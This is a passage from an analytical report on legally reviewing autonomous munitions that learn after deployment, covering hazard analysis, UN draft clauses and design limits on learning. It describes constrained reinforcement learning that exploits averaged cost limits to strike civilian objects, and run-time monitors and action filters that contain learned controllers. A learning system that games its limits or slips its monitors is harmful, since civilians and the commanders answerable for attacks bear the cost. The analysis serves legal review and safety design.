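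This proposal is attractive to a unit under fire because the tenth munition could recognise a disguise that the first had missed. But if the first munition mistook a covered tractor for a tank, it would pass on that error, making the next munition more likely to attack tractors.

### Finding the failures

The munition's legally relevant functions are to stay within its set area and time limit, recognise tanks, leave protected people and objects alone, choose when and how to strike, and break off the attack if the situation changes. It should also record what it did. Staying within the area matters legally because the commander judged proportionality on assumptions about who was there.

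Finding the failures is harder because engineers asked what could go wrong tend to think first of broken parts, and a learning weapon can attack the wrong vehicle with every part working. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits this problem because it treats accidents as failures of control.

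The analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that lead to them. For the example munition, one dangerous state is a dive towards a vehicle that is not a military objective. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands and receives feedback. The commander controls the launch crew, the crew controls the munition and its mission software controls the dive. For every command, the analysts ask what would happen if:

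- it did not come when needed;
- it came when it should not;
- it came too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

They finish by working out how each of these could come about.

Drawing the example munition this way shows that the learning algorithm is a controller, which a list of parts might omit. The algorithm in effect gives commands to the recognition model by changing what the model identifies as a tank, but it gets no feedback when it makes the model worse. The analysts can ask the same questions about its command, "install this change". The launch station might install a change learned from a tractor, install a good change out of order, before anyone has tested it, or keep a change for weeks after the enemy has stopped using the disguise.

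Suppose a farmer throws netting over a combine harvester to hide it from aircraft, and a munition attacks the harvester. The camera and the boundary check worked, and the model identified what it had learned to identify from earlier munitions. More dependable components would not have prevented the attack, but checking the learned change before installing it might have.

STPA does not give probabilities, and it can miss anything the analysts leave out of their diagram. It can also produce a very long list of failures. Reviewers can use it to find where a measure might be needed, but they still have to judge which failures are likely or grave enough to matter.

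### Choosing measures

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, began from the fact that an autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They concluded that users need "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and must be able to limit those effects as IHL requires. They sorted the controls that could achieve this into three types:

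- **Parameters of use** restrict the type of target and task, the area and duration, and the weapon's effects. They also cover deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
- **Controls on the environment** keep the weapon to places without civilians or civilian objects, or keep civilians away while it operates.
- **Human-machine interaction** lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

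Sorting measures this way helps a reviewer notice when too many of them depend on the same thing. Human supervision of the example munition fails if the enemy jams its radio. Control of the environment fails if a family drives into the operating area to fetch its belongings. An onboard timer still works in both cases, although it won't stop an unlawful attack that happens before it runs out. Any failure that only one type of measure addresses deserves further review.

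The three types describe how people limit and supervise a weapon in use. Limits on what a weapon may change in itself fit only loosely among the parameters of use, so a reviewer of a learning weapon should treat them separately. Boulanin and colleagues avoided tying their controls to particular technologies so that the controls would still apply as technologies changed. As a result, their types offer little guidance on a problem specific to learning systems.

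For each failure, the reviewer can look for measures that prevent it, limit the damage or detect it. In the covered tractor example, people could prevent the error from spreading by testing each learned change before the launch station installs it. Keeping the munition away from farmland limits the harm, as does the rule of one attack per flight. Regular tests on pictures of covered tractors would detect that the model had begun to misidentify them. Prevention is preferable because detection may come only after an attack, but a reviewer who can't be sure of preventing a failure needs the other kinds of measures too.

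The table applies these steps to the example munition. A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks how the system behaves during use and can block an action or switch the system to a safe fallback.

| Function | Legal duty | How learning could make it fail | Control measure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the 20 km² box for 30 minutes (invented figures) | Precautions; proportionality | The munition learns to search beyond the boundary, where it has seen more tanks | Run-time monitor with a fixed boundary and timer that learning cannot alter | Flights in which testers push the munition towards the edge and jam its navigation |
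| Recognise disguised tanks | Distinction; duty to verify targets | It learns from its own mistakes that covered tractors are tanks | No learned change takes effect until people have tested it | Error rates on covered civilian vehicles before and after learning |
| Leave protected people and objects alone | Distinction; protection of medical units | It forgets objects it seldom sees, such as ambulances | Fixed minimum performance on protected objects; rejection of any change that falls below it | The same protected-object tests repeated after every change |
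| Choose when and how to strike | Proportionality; choice of means and methods | It learns to wait until vehicles gather where people are | No learning about timing or approach; a commander's ban on strikes near buildings | Simulated missions with bystanders in varied places |
| Break off an attack | Duty to cancel or suspend | It learns a faster dive that leaves no time to abort | Fixed dive profile; automatic abort if people appear near the target | Timed abort trials, including trials with the radio jammed |
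| Record its decisions | Duty to investigate breaches | A new version replaces the one that made the decision | Storage of every model version and transmission of images before impact | Investigators reconstruct a test attack from the records alone |

Some entries conflict with the developer's proposal. If people must test every learned change, the tenth munition may have to wait hours or days, instead of minutes, to benefit from the first one's flight. A commander may find that too slow, but the delay is the only point in the proposed system at which a person could catch the tractor error before it spread.

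The evidence has to come from tests that the weapon could fail. A developer's assurance that learning can't affect the boundary check is only a claim about the design, so reviewers need results from testers who have tried hard, without success, to make the munition learn to cross the boundary. For the same reason, pictures of disguised tanks are not enough to test the recognition function. They test whether the munition finds its targets, but compliance with distinction depends on what it does with civilian objects that resemble those targets.

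### Using scenarios

A hazard analysis identifies possible failures without placing them in a setting. Reviewers can examine these failures in the settings described in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The compendium contains scenarios on land, at sea and in the air for two fictional conflicts, one between the states of Alpha and Beta and the other between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario starts from a military task and treats an autonomous weapon as one possible way to carry it out. The compendium includes legal questions but no legal conclusions.

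Every scenario has variables such as civilian presence, the reliability of intelligence, environmental factors and loss of communications. Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. For the example munition, the villagers might be gone and the intelligence an hour old in a favourable version. In an adverse version, villagers are driving home along the only road. In the uncertain version, nobody knows whether they have left. A reviewer could easily approve the munition for the favourable case and refuse it for the adverse one, then find that most real missions are uncertain. The reviewer therefore needs to set a condition for when the commander lacks good information, for example that the commander must not launch unless someone has observed the box within the previous hour.

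Users can start from an existing weapon and ask where they could use it lawfully, or start from an intended use and work back to technical requirements. Persi Paoli and colleagues give sensing accuracy, human override and the precision of geofencing (an electronic boundary) as examples of such requirements. Working backwards is especially useful while designers can still change the weapon. If the munition must operate where the enemy jams radio signals, a human override can't be the only way to stop an unlawful dive.

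The scenarios don't specify weapons, so users have to supply the weapon's characteristics and may add variables. For a learning weapon, the obvious variable to add is its history since delivery. A reviewer could run the same village scenario with the munition as delivered, after a month among disguised tanks, and after a month of enemy deception. Without this variable, even a demanding set of scenarios would test only the weapon as delivered.

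### How good is good enough

The steps so far don't establish how often the munition may be wrong, and IHL gives no percentage. In the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), Lauren Sanders and Copeland ask whether states should require a machine to match a human or do better. They suggest that the standard may vary with the task and surroundings, but they don't settle the question, and no treaty has settled it either.

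The case for a human-equivalent standard starts from existing law, which expects people to act reasonably, not perfectly. Sanders and Copeland recall that in the *Galić* case the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked at what a reasonable commander would have concluded. It judged whether people were civilians by signs such as their clothing, activity and age, and judged objects by signs such as their movement, shape, colour and speed. If a machine can read those signs as well as a reasonable soldier, its supporters can ask why the law should demand more of it. Refusing to use the machine might also leave the job to soldiers who make more mistakes.

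The human-equivalent standard is hard to apply because human performance is hard to measure. A rested pilot with a clear picture and a frightened conscript at night have very different error rates, and armies seldom know either. Sanders and Copeland think the comparison may be impossible to make because conflicts are so varied and uncertain. Even if a weapon and a soldier have the same average error rate, their errors can follow different patterns. A soldier who mistakes one tractor for a tank may recognise the next, whereas a thousand munitions with the same model may all make the same mistake. This difference weakens the standard most for weapons that share what they learn.

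Those who want a machine to do better than a human can point to that repetition, and an uncrewed munition risks nobody's life by waiting for a clearer view. A state may also adopt a higher standard as policy even if the law does not require it. But too high a standard may exclude a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than the artillery a commander will use instead. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous system used for the same effect. This comparison is more practical because an army is more likely to have records for its existing missiles than for the judgement of an average soldier.

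A standard can also depend on the consequences of failure. Sanders and Copeland expect a stricter standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited place. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the example munition mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines for tanks, which is another invented figure. If there are n civilian vehicles in the box and no tanks, the chance that it attacks one of them is:

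P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

With two civilian vehicles, P is about 2%. With 40, it is about 33%, even though the error rate per vehicle is still one in 100. Developers could bring P back to 2% by cutting that rate to about one in 2,000, or the commander could choose a box with fewer civilian vehicles. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the munition might mistake one model of tractor for a tank nearly every time, so the kinds of vehicle present matter as well as their number. The number of people inside them matters too, since mistaking a full bus for a tank is far worse than mistaking an abandoned lorry.

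Critics can object that a standard based on consequences leaves too much discretion to the state that wants the weapon. An army under pressure may decide that the consequences are tolerable because it needs the munition, and another army may decide differently on the same facts. This objection is serious, but a reviewer can partly meet it by setting the acceptable risk in writing before seeing the test results, and by never accepting worse compliance than the available alternative would achieve. With those safeguards, this standard is the most useful of the three for choosing control measures, because the reviewer can use it to calculate how much a better model or an emptier box would help.

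### Making the decision

The law permits some residual risk. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still mistakenly hits a civilian vehicle has not necessarily broken the rule of distinction. Other risks are ones no one can accept. For example, a general's approval does not make an indiscriminate munition lawful. The reviewer therefore has to separate the legal question from the military one and name the person who will answer for any remaining risk.

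Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say that reviews can prevent the use of inherently unlawful weapons and restrict the use of others where they cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with IHL. Most learning weapons that pass review will probably have restrictions. Together, these restrictions define an operating envelope, meaning the targets, places, times, conditions and number of attacks for which the reviewer approves the weapon.

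A condition is useful only if someone can tell whether people are obeying it. "Use with caution near civilians" is too vague for a launch crew to check. A crew can check a condition such as "Do not launch unless someone has observed the box within the past hour and counted no more than two civilian vehicles" (again, invented figures), and investigators can later examine whether the crew obeyed it. Boulanin notes that states can write such conditions into rules of engagement or operating procedures, where the people who decide whether to launch will see them.

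On the facts given, a reviewer could reasonably approve the example munition with a frozen model for use in boxes with almost no civilian traffic, if it passed its tests. The reviewer should refuse the field learning that the developer proposes, because the launch station installs changes that no person has tested, and an error can reach the next munition within minutes. Approval with conditions would be easier to defend if the developer submitted a version that holds each change for testing, and the tests also showed that the munition still recognised protected objects after learning.

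### Missing information and opaque models

The reasoning above assumes that the reviewer knows how the munition works. A state that buys the munition abroad may receive a summary of the manufacturer's tests but no access to the training data or software. Boulanin reports practitioners' advice to examine the evidence from the manufacturer and the intended user, and to run further tests if necessary, but warns that testing autonomous weapons takes considerable technical skill and money.

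A buyer has the most power to obtain information before signing the contract, which is another reason to involve lawyers early. If the seller still won't disclose something, the reviewer can treat the missing information as a risk and set stricter conditions. For example, a buyer who can't find out how the munition learns could require the seller to disable learning, but would still need a way to confirm that it was off. If the buyer can't confirm this, the only safe option may be to reject the munition.

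A neural network is hard to understand even with full access to it. Engineers can hand over millions of parameters without being able to explain what combination of tyres and timber the model associates with a tank. One reply is that the law judges attacks by what people do and what they could foresee, so thorough tests of the munition's behaviour can matter more than an explanation of its inner workings. This argument is fairly strong for a frozen model used in a narrow range of conditions, but weaker for a model that changes after the tests.

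The ICRC goes further and, as Persi Paoli and colleagues report, recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. A munition that installed learned changes without testing them would have difficulty meeting that standard.

Opacity also makes it harder to investigate an unlawful attack. Sanders and Copeland note that engineers can trace a decision back to its inputs in some neural networks but not in others, and they want states to assess whether a weapon can keep adequate records. For the example munition, those records include the model version in use at the time of the attack, since the current version would differ from the one that selected the target.

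### Few reviews, little publicity and no outside check

A good method is useful only in states that conduct reviews. In April 2016, a briefing paper by the British campaign group Article 36 put the number of states known to have a review process at under thirty. Jevglevskaja's later figure of at least twenty is consistent with this. States that conduct reviews don't all apply the same law. Boulanin reports that Sweden, Switzerland and Britain see value in considering human rights law as well, because soldiers may use a weapon for law enforcement, for instance on a peacekeeping mission. Reviewers in different countries could therefore attach different conditions to the same weapon.

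The campaign group's main objection is that each state judges its own weapons. A state need not disclose its reviews, outsiders have no formal way to object, and no international body checks the result. The known review teams are small and consist mostly of lawyers. The group also says there is a lack of evidence that reviews have prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. This point is weaker than it sounds, since a design that officials dropped after early legal advice would probably leave no public record. But the same secrecy prevents defenders of reviews from showing that reviews work.

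The group concludes from this that states need common international rules, including limits on autonomy, and should not treat better national reviews as a substitute. In another paper, Article 36 accepts that reviews would help to apply such rules but argues that reviewers need a specific legal duty of human control to test weapons against. The argument is persuasive as far as consistency goes, but the work described here would still be needed under a shared rule, because somebody would have to determine whether a particular munition complied with it.

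States have responded mainly by sharing information, and Australia has done the most to organise this. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* describes a study of states' submissions that identified 18 points for discussion, on themes including independence in reviews and modifications that require a new review. Experts refined these points at a meeting in Sydney in March 2023. A second Sydney meeting, in April 2024, brought together experts from eight states, according to *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the presentations that government experts gave on their national practice at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025.

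Australia has also made an outline of its review procedure public. Copeland wrote in 2024 that the Australian Defence Force had revised its internal guide to weapons reviews. One part sets out definitions and responsibilities, another explains the traditional steps to legal officers, and a new part adds the functional review for emerging technology. The force planned to test the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by March 2026. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes tools that Australian defence scientists have published separately for managing the ethical and legal risks of military AI.

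If a state publishes its review procedure, outsiders can judge whether it asks sensible questions, but they still can't see the answers. The campaign group observed in 2016 that governments tend to share how they conduct reviews and say little about what those reviews decided. A state could describe an excellent functional review and then approve the example munition on poor evidence without anyone outside knowing.

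Sanders and Copeland write that after an attack, the fact-finding commission established under Additional Protocol I could examine a state's weapon review while investigating an alleged violation. They add that states rarely consider or use this mechanism. The state may also have to pay compensation if the weapon caused unlawful harm. Both possibilities give a government some reason to keep a careful record of its review, but they come too late to protect the people harmed in the attack.

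States could allow more scrutiny beforehand without revealing how their weapons perform. Persi Paoli and colleagues intend their fictional scenarios partly to let governments compare their safeguards and interpretations of the law without disclosing sensitive capabilities. Several states could work through the same village scenario, each with its own undisclosed munition in mind, and publish only the conditions they would attach. If one state allowed untested learning and the others refused it, that state would at least have to explain why.

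## Limits on what the weapon may learn

A reviewer who rejects the example munition's untested learning still has to tell the developer what would be acceptable. Designs range from no learning to free learning within bounds that the learning can't alter. Less restrictive designs adapt faster but give the reviewer less evidence about the version of the weapon that will eventually attack.

### A frozen model

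Freezing the model is the strictest option and the easiest to check, but the freeze has to cover everything the munition keeps from one flight to the next. Many image networks contain layers that rescale their inputs using stored averages. If a programmer switches off training for the rest of the model but leaves those layers in training mode, the averages shift with every flight. Confidence thresholds, saved pictures of earlier targets and written notes like those of the island agents can also change the weapon's behaviour.

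Engineers can enforce this with memory that the munition can read but not write. They can also use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if even one character of the file changes. The munition recalculates it at power-up and stays disarmed if the result differs from the approved code. A tester can play the same recorded flight through a munition before and after a month of use, and the outputs should match apart from tiny rounding differences.

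Civil aviation regulators also distinguish systems that are fixed before use from those that keep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, but does not yet cover learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as needing different kinds of safety assurance. But weapons reviewers lack civil aviation's plentiful flight data, and they must also account for enemies trying to mislead the software.

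A munition whose learning is frozen will keep missing tanks covered in tyres until people install an update, which is a serious military disadvantage for some armies.

### Learning that waits for people

In a gated design, the munition collects data and may calculate changes to its model, but nothing it learns affects an attack until people have tested and installed it. A candidate model can run beside the approved one during a flight. Both receive the same images, so engineers can later compare what each would have done, but only the approved model is connected to the flight controls and warhead. The munition should also save a random sample of the objects it ignored, because if it saved only those it classified as tanks, the next round of training data would contain hardly any ambulances.

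People then label the images, retrain the model and repeat the original tests, including those on protected objects. If the new version passes, an authorised person signs it with a cryptographic key. The munition accepts only signed versions, and the unit keeps the previous version in case it needs to revert. In the example munition, this procedure would replace the launch station's automatic loading.

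The approval gate is only as reliable as the people who operate it. Someone who has to rule on forty updates a week, while front-line units are asking for them, may soon approve them just because a screen shows a green light. Labels can also be wrong, because a person looking at a blurred picture of netting may be no better than the model at identifying what is underneath.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose testers accept any update that lowers the munition's accuracy at recognising ambulances by no more than half a percentage point. Ten updates could then lower it from 99% to 94%, and each would pass. To prevent this, testers can compare each version with the one the lawyers originally approved.

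### Learning outside target recognition

A looser design lets some functions learn in flight while target recognition stays frozen. Navigation is an obvious candidate. A munition that loses its satellite signal can estimate its position by matching the ground below to a stored map, and check those estimates when the signal returns. A weapon rarely gets such reliable feedback about its targets.

The separation has to exist in the software as well as in the documentation. Designers often save computing power by letting several functions share the first layers of one network. If navigation learning changes those shared layers, the recognition layers receive different inputs and may make different errors, even though they themselves have not changed. Using separate networks or freezing the shared layers avoids this.

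Even if the munition uses separate networks for navigation and recognition, what one learns can affect how well the other works. Suppose the munition learns a lower route that avoids jamming. Its camera now sees vehicles from a flatter angle, and in Shaya's radar tests recognition fell sharply as the viewing angle moved away from those used in training. The recognition model is still frozen, but the error rates the reviewer relied on no longer apply. A reviewer can require the munition to keep its learned routes within the heights and angles at which testers measured recognition.

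Learning to fly can also be dangerous. In 1967 an adaptive control system, which adjusted its own settings in flight, contributed to the break-up of a NASA X-15 rocket plane and the death of its pilot, Michael Adams.

### Learning only to hold fire

William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force legal officer who writes on weapons law, distinguishes learning that makes a weapon more restrained from learning that loosens the limits on what it attacks. Engineers can build this distinction into a weapon by giving the learned part a veto and no other power:

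attack = (frozen model accepts the target) AND (learned model does not veto it)

The structure of the software prevents the munition from attacking any object that the frozen model would have rejected, whatever the learned model does. If the learning goes badly wrong, the munition holds fire too often.

Limiting the learned part to vetoing targets also makes testing possible. The munition is least restrained when the learned part vetoes nothing. It then behaves exactly like the frozen model, which testers can examine before approval. Because learning that can only remove targets can be tested in this way, Lundgren and Wood's claim that a system able to alter itself in real time almost certainly can't be properly tested is too broad. Their claim does hold for learning that can add targets.

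However, the guarantee covers each object separately, and a mission may involve several. For example, there may be a tank on a road and, a kilometre further on, a covered tractor that the frozen model misidentifies as a tank. Without learning, the munition would attack the tank and never reach the tractor, but if a mistaken veto stops that attack, it flies on and attacks the tractor. A reviewer could deal with this by requiring the munition to fly home after a veto, although this would waste more flights. Learning to delay an attack needs similar care, because a vehicle that was alone when the munition found it may be in a village a few minutes later.

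An enemy could teach such a munition to hold fire by copying whatever triggers the veto. That would make the weapon less effective militarily but no less lawful. The developer of the example munition has a more basic problem, because the frozen model already fails to recognise disguised tanks and a veto can't add them to the set of targets. The developer could start with a frozen model that accepts almost anything tank-shaped and let learning narrow it. But the munition would carry that broad model on its first flight, so the model would have to pass review without any help from learning.

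### Free learning with a limit on cost

The loosest design lets everything learn, including target selection, within bounds that engineers set in advance. They can put a bound into the training goal itself. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which the system counts separately:

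maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward from a mission, C is the total cost, d is the limit and E is the average over many missions. A common method replaces the limit with a penalty weighted by λ. The system maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), while the training program raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average cost is below d. The policy can exceed the limit for long periods before λ settles. This harms nobody in a simulator, but a weapon learning in the field would be carrying out real attacks during those periods.

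This improves on a reward that leaves out bystanders, but the limit applies to an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 1 when the munition strikes a civilian object and 0 when it doesn't, and that d is 0.01. The limit then allows ten strikes on civilian objects over 1,000 missions. All ten could occur in 100 missions near villages, a rate of one in ten, with none in the other 900 missions over open country. If bolder behaviour also destroys more tanks, the policy with the highest reward will usually be one that strikes civilian objects as often as the limit allows.

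Distinction and proportionality apply to each attack, so a commander can't offset one unlawful strike with ninety-nine lawful ones. Setting d at zero removes the allowance in theory, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if every one is zero. But the only policy certain to satisfy that limit may be never to attack. Something must also assign the cost of each strike, and a munition that has mistaken a bus for a tank will record a cost of zero for destroying the bus unless someone corrects it.

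### Action filters and run-time monitors

A limit that must hold every time has to sit outside the learning. Engineers can use an action filter, which checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it takes effect. In the example munition, the filter would be part of a run-time monitor, and the following cycle would repeat many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a turn or a dive.
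2. The monitor reads the munition's position, speed and height, from its own sensors where possible.
3. It predicts where the action would take the munition in the next few seconds.
4. It compares that prediction with rules that learning can't alter.
5. If the action satisfies the rules, the monitor passes it to the flight controls.
6. If not, the monitor blocks it and hands control to a fallback controller, a simple frozen program that might turn the munition back, disarm it and fly it home.

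The monitor has to step in while the fallback can still succeed. In an invented example, a munition is flying straight at the edge of its box at 40 metres a second. It covers 20 metres in the half-second the monitor needs to react, and another 160 metres towards the edge while turning. If its estimated position could be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor must act at least 230 metres from the edge. The drawback of such a hard limit is that the margin takes up about a fifth of the area in a box measuring four kilometres by five. Jamming makes the position less certain, which widens the margin until the only safe action is to abandon the mission.

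The monitor can enforce these limits only if every command to the controls passes through it. It needs its own processor and memory that the learning algorithm can't write to. It also needs sole control of the arming circuit, so that the warhead stays safe if the monitor fails. Designers must also feed each override back to the learning algorithm. Otherwise the algorithm will wrongly learn that its own proposal produced the result of the fallback's action.

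Aircraft already rely on this idea. Many US Air Force F-16s carry a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground and takes over from the pilot in time to pull up. ASTM F3269, a civil standard for uncrewed aircraft, describes how a simpler, trusted monitor can overrule a function that is too complex to verify in the usual way and so keep it within limits.

At a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return after which people can no longer abort the attack, and argued that onboard software could still abort it at any time. That is a little optimistic, because software can't pull a munition out of its dive close to the ground. It might still be able to disarm the warhead, which is a reason to give the monitor control of the arming circuit.

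### What a filter can't measure

These monitors work because height, speed and distance are physical quantities that sensors can measure. No sensor measures whether a person is a civilian or whether a lorry is carrying shells. People judge whether someone is a civilian from appearance, behaviour and context, and that judgement is partly legal. To enforce the rule "never dive at a civilian vehicle", the monitor needs a recognition model to label each vehicle. If that model labels a covered tractor as a tank, the monitor does not block the attack on the tractor, even though the monitor itself is working correctly.

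A second, frozen recognition model inside the monitor would help if it failed on different objects from the first. Suppose each model mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If their errors are unrelated, both make the mistake on only one civilian vehicle in 10,000. But if half the vehicles that one model misidentifies are also misidentified by the other, which is plausible when developers train both on similar pictures, the rate is one in 200. Requiring both models to agree also means the munition misses more real targets. If each model recognises 90% of tanks and their misses are unrelated, both recognise only 81%.

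Engineers can instead write rules about what sensors can measure, though these are rough substitutes. A rule against diving at anything shorter than six metres would spare most cars but not a combine harvester. A thermal camera can detect people standing beside a vehicle, so the monitor can block a dive near them, but the camera can't show whether the crew inside has decided to surrender. A reviewer should still want such rules, because they reduce harm even when the recognition model is wrong. But they can't establish that the target is lawful. Evidence for that has to come from tests of the recognition model, and those tests go out of date when learning changes the model.

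### The UN clause on self-modification

States in the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, have tried to draft a limit on learning. Under the group's December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", which expressly includes modification through real-time machine learning. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, an earlier paper by the campaign group Article 36, listed preventing changes in systems without meaningful human control among the core elements of effective rules.

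The draft did not define mission parameters, but the term most naturally covers the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements listed in the neighbouring clause. If so, the clause on mission parameters would stop the example munition from extending its own box or adding lorries to its list of targets. It might not stop the most important fault, in which the recognition model learns to classify covered tractors as tanks while the munition's target type remains "tanks". A reviewer should therefore treat a learned change in what the model recognises as a change of mission parameters, however the setting is labelled.

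Acheson reported that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 were uneasy about the word "significantly", and that a few participants wanted any modification of an AI system to lead to new training and technical support. By 1 September the draft used "substantially" instead and allowed changes that a human had executed or authorised. The chair had also deleted the words "while active in an operational context", a change Denmark welcomed. Without those words, the clause could more easily cover changes made between flights, such as those the example munition's launch station would install.

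The United Nations transcript for that day shows that governments disagreed about the requirement for human authorisation at least as much as about the adverb. Israel wanted to replace the requirement with a ban on modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL", arguing that lawful updates could take place within predefined legal and technical constraints without real-time human involvement. China feared that the clause implied constant human control, and the United States called the clause problematic in both practice and law. Belgium, by contrast, worried that "a human" could be anybody, including an employee of the manufacturer who approves a change the weapon has proposed. It asked for the words "a human operating the system".

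Israel's version would be much harder to apply in advance. An inspector can check whether someone authorised a change, but may not be able to tell whether it leads to a violation until after an attack. Belgium identified a real gap, though its wording might not close it well. The gate described earlier requires knowledge of both the mission and how to test a new model. An operator under fire is poorly placed to do that testing, and the manufacturer's engineer, who can do it, doesn't know the mission.

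On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair described the edits to the clause as mainly stylistic and said that terms like "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". Neither word sets a numerical threshold, but lawyers in other fields commonly call a fact material if it would affect a reasonable person's decision. Reviewers can therefore ask whether the commander or the reviewer would have decided differently if they had known of the change.

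The size of a change in the software is a poor guide to whether the change is material. Nguyen and colleagues' detector lost most of its ability even though its parameters hardly changed. Even a small change in performance can be material. If learning raised the example munition's error rate on civilian vehicles from 1% to 3% (invented figures), the chance of its attacking one of 40 civilian vehicles in a box without tanks would rise from about 33% to about 70%.

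The word "material" comes from a late draft. Delegates discussed the paragraph informally that same evening and were still finalising the report the next day, so anyone relying on the clause should use the wording in the adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The clause was still in the text, by then numbered 36D, when Türkiye stated its interpretation a few hours before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands 36D as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, as long as it stays within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

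Much of Türkiye's reading is uncontroversial, since a weapon that navigates itself within an approved area hasn't modified its mission. Self-protection is more delicate because it could mean dodging a missile or firing at whatever launched it, and firing back is an attack on a target. Advance authorisation also needs a limit, because the clause would restrain nothing if a commander could authorise a munition before launch to learn whatever it needs. Türkiye didn't claim that much, and its interpretation doesn't bind other states.

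States also disagreed about whether the measures in this list, including the clause on modification, are requirements. The ICRC insisted that they are a minimum and that all of them apply to autonomous weapons, though the details vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them every time. A state that believes the measures are not always required could accept the clause and still field a weapon that learns freely, by arguing that other measures were enough.

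### Whether to ban field learning in targeting

Supporters of a ban can point to the commander's duty to judge before launch what an attack is likely to do. Learning in flight may change the likely effects after that judgement. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Switzerland asked how a state can comply with the law if it can't predict the effects of the system it wants to use. The civilian experiments give this worry some support, since Sójka and colleagues' model improved early on and then got worse.

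Earlier in the same debate, Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, or for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability, only for enough to anticipate a weapon's effects. Soldiers are unpredictable too, but armies have long experience of how soldiers go wrong and can question them afterwards. There is no comparable public record for targeting models that learn in combat.

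The best argument for allowing field learning is that a frozen model can be dangerous too. If the region's farmers use a harvester that wasn't in the training images, a munition with a frozen model may mistake it for a tank on every flight, whereas one that learns might stop making that mistake. An enemy may also change its disguises faster than engineers can issue updates, and jamming may block those updates. A practical objection to a ban is that outsiders can't tell from a strike whether the model was frozen, so a state that obeyed the ban might face one that didn't.

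Most of these benefits are available without free learning. A veto could stop attacks on the harvester if the munition could reliably detect its mistake. New disguises require a faster gate, with testers and test images ready before the fighting starts. The example munition flies for 30 minutes and attacks once, so it has little time to learn during a flight, and an update on the ground could provide anything it would gain from jam-proof learning. A ban would be hard to verify from outside, but limits on field learning would be at least as hard, and a state's own reviewers can check a frozen model's hash in seconds.

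On present evidence, states have good reason to ban field learning that can add to what a weapon will attack, and much less reason to ban learned vetoes, or navigation learning that stays within tested conditions. Long trials could change that assessment if testers knew the true identity of every object, tried to deceive the weapon, and found that its errors on civilian objects stayed low for months. The military case for an exception is strongest for a weapon such as an underwater vehicle that can't receive updates during months out of contact. But an exception would also be hardest to justify there, because nobody could inspect, before an attack, what the vehicle had learned.

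## Limits on where, when and against what the weapon may be used

Even a munition whose learning is frozen will sometimes attack the wrong vehicle. How often it does so depends partly on what it encounters, which a commander can control by keeping the munition within its approved operating envelope.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, explains why the law makes such limits necessary. Commanders don't know which object an autonomous weapon will strike, so they must judge in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a munition that could fly anywhere over a province for a week. Restricting the weapon to a small area and a short flight leaves few enough possible strikes for a commander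 to assess.

Militaries already apply such limits to a large extent. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Human operators supervise almost all of the weapons, many of which are fixed in place. But the ICRC also sees militaries starting to loosen these constraints.

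### Target profiles

A commander may use the example munition against tanks, but it will attack whatever matches its target profile. In a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes, the campaign group Article 36 defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system applies force. An anti-vehicle mine might have the profile "anything that presses down with more than 150 kilograms", which includes tanks, buses and cows.

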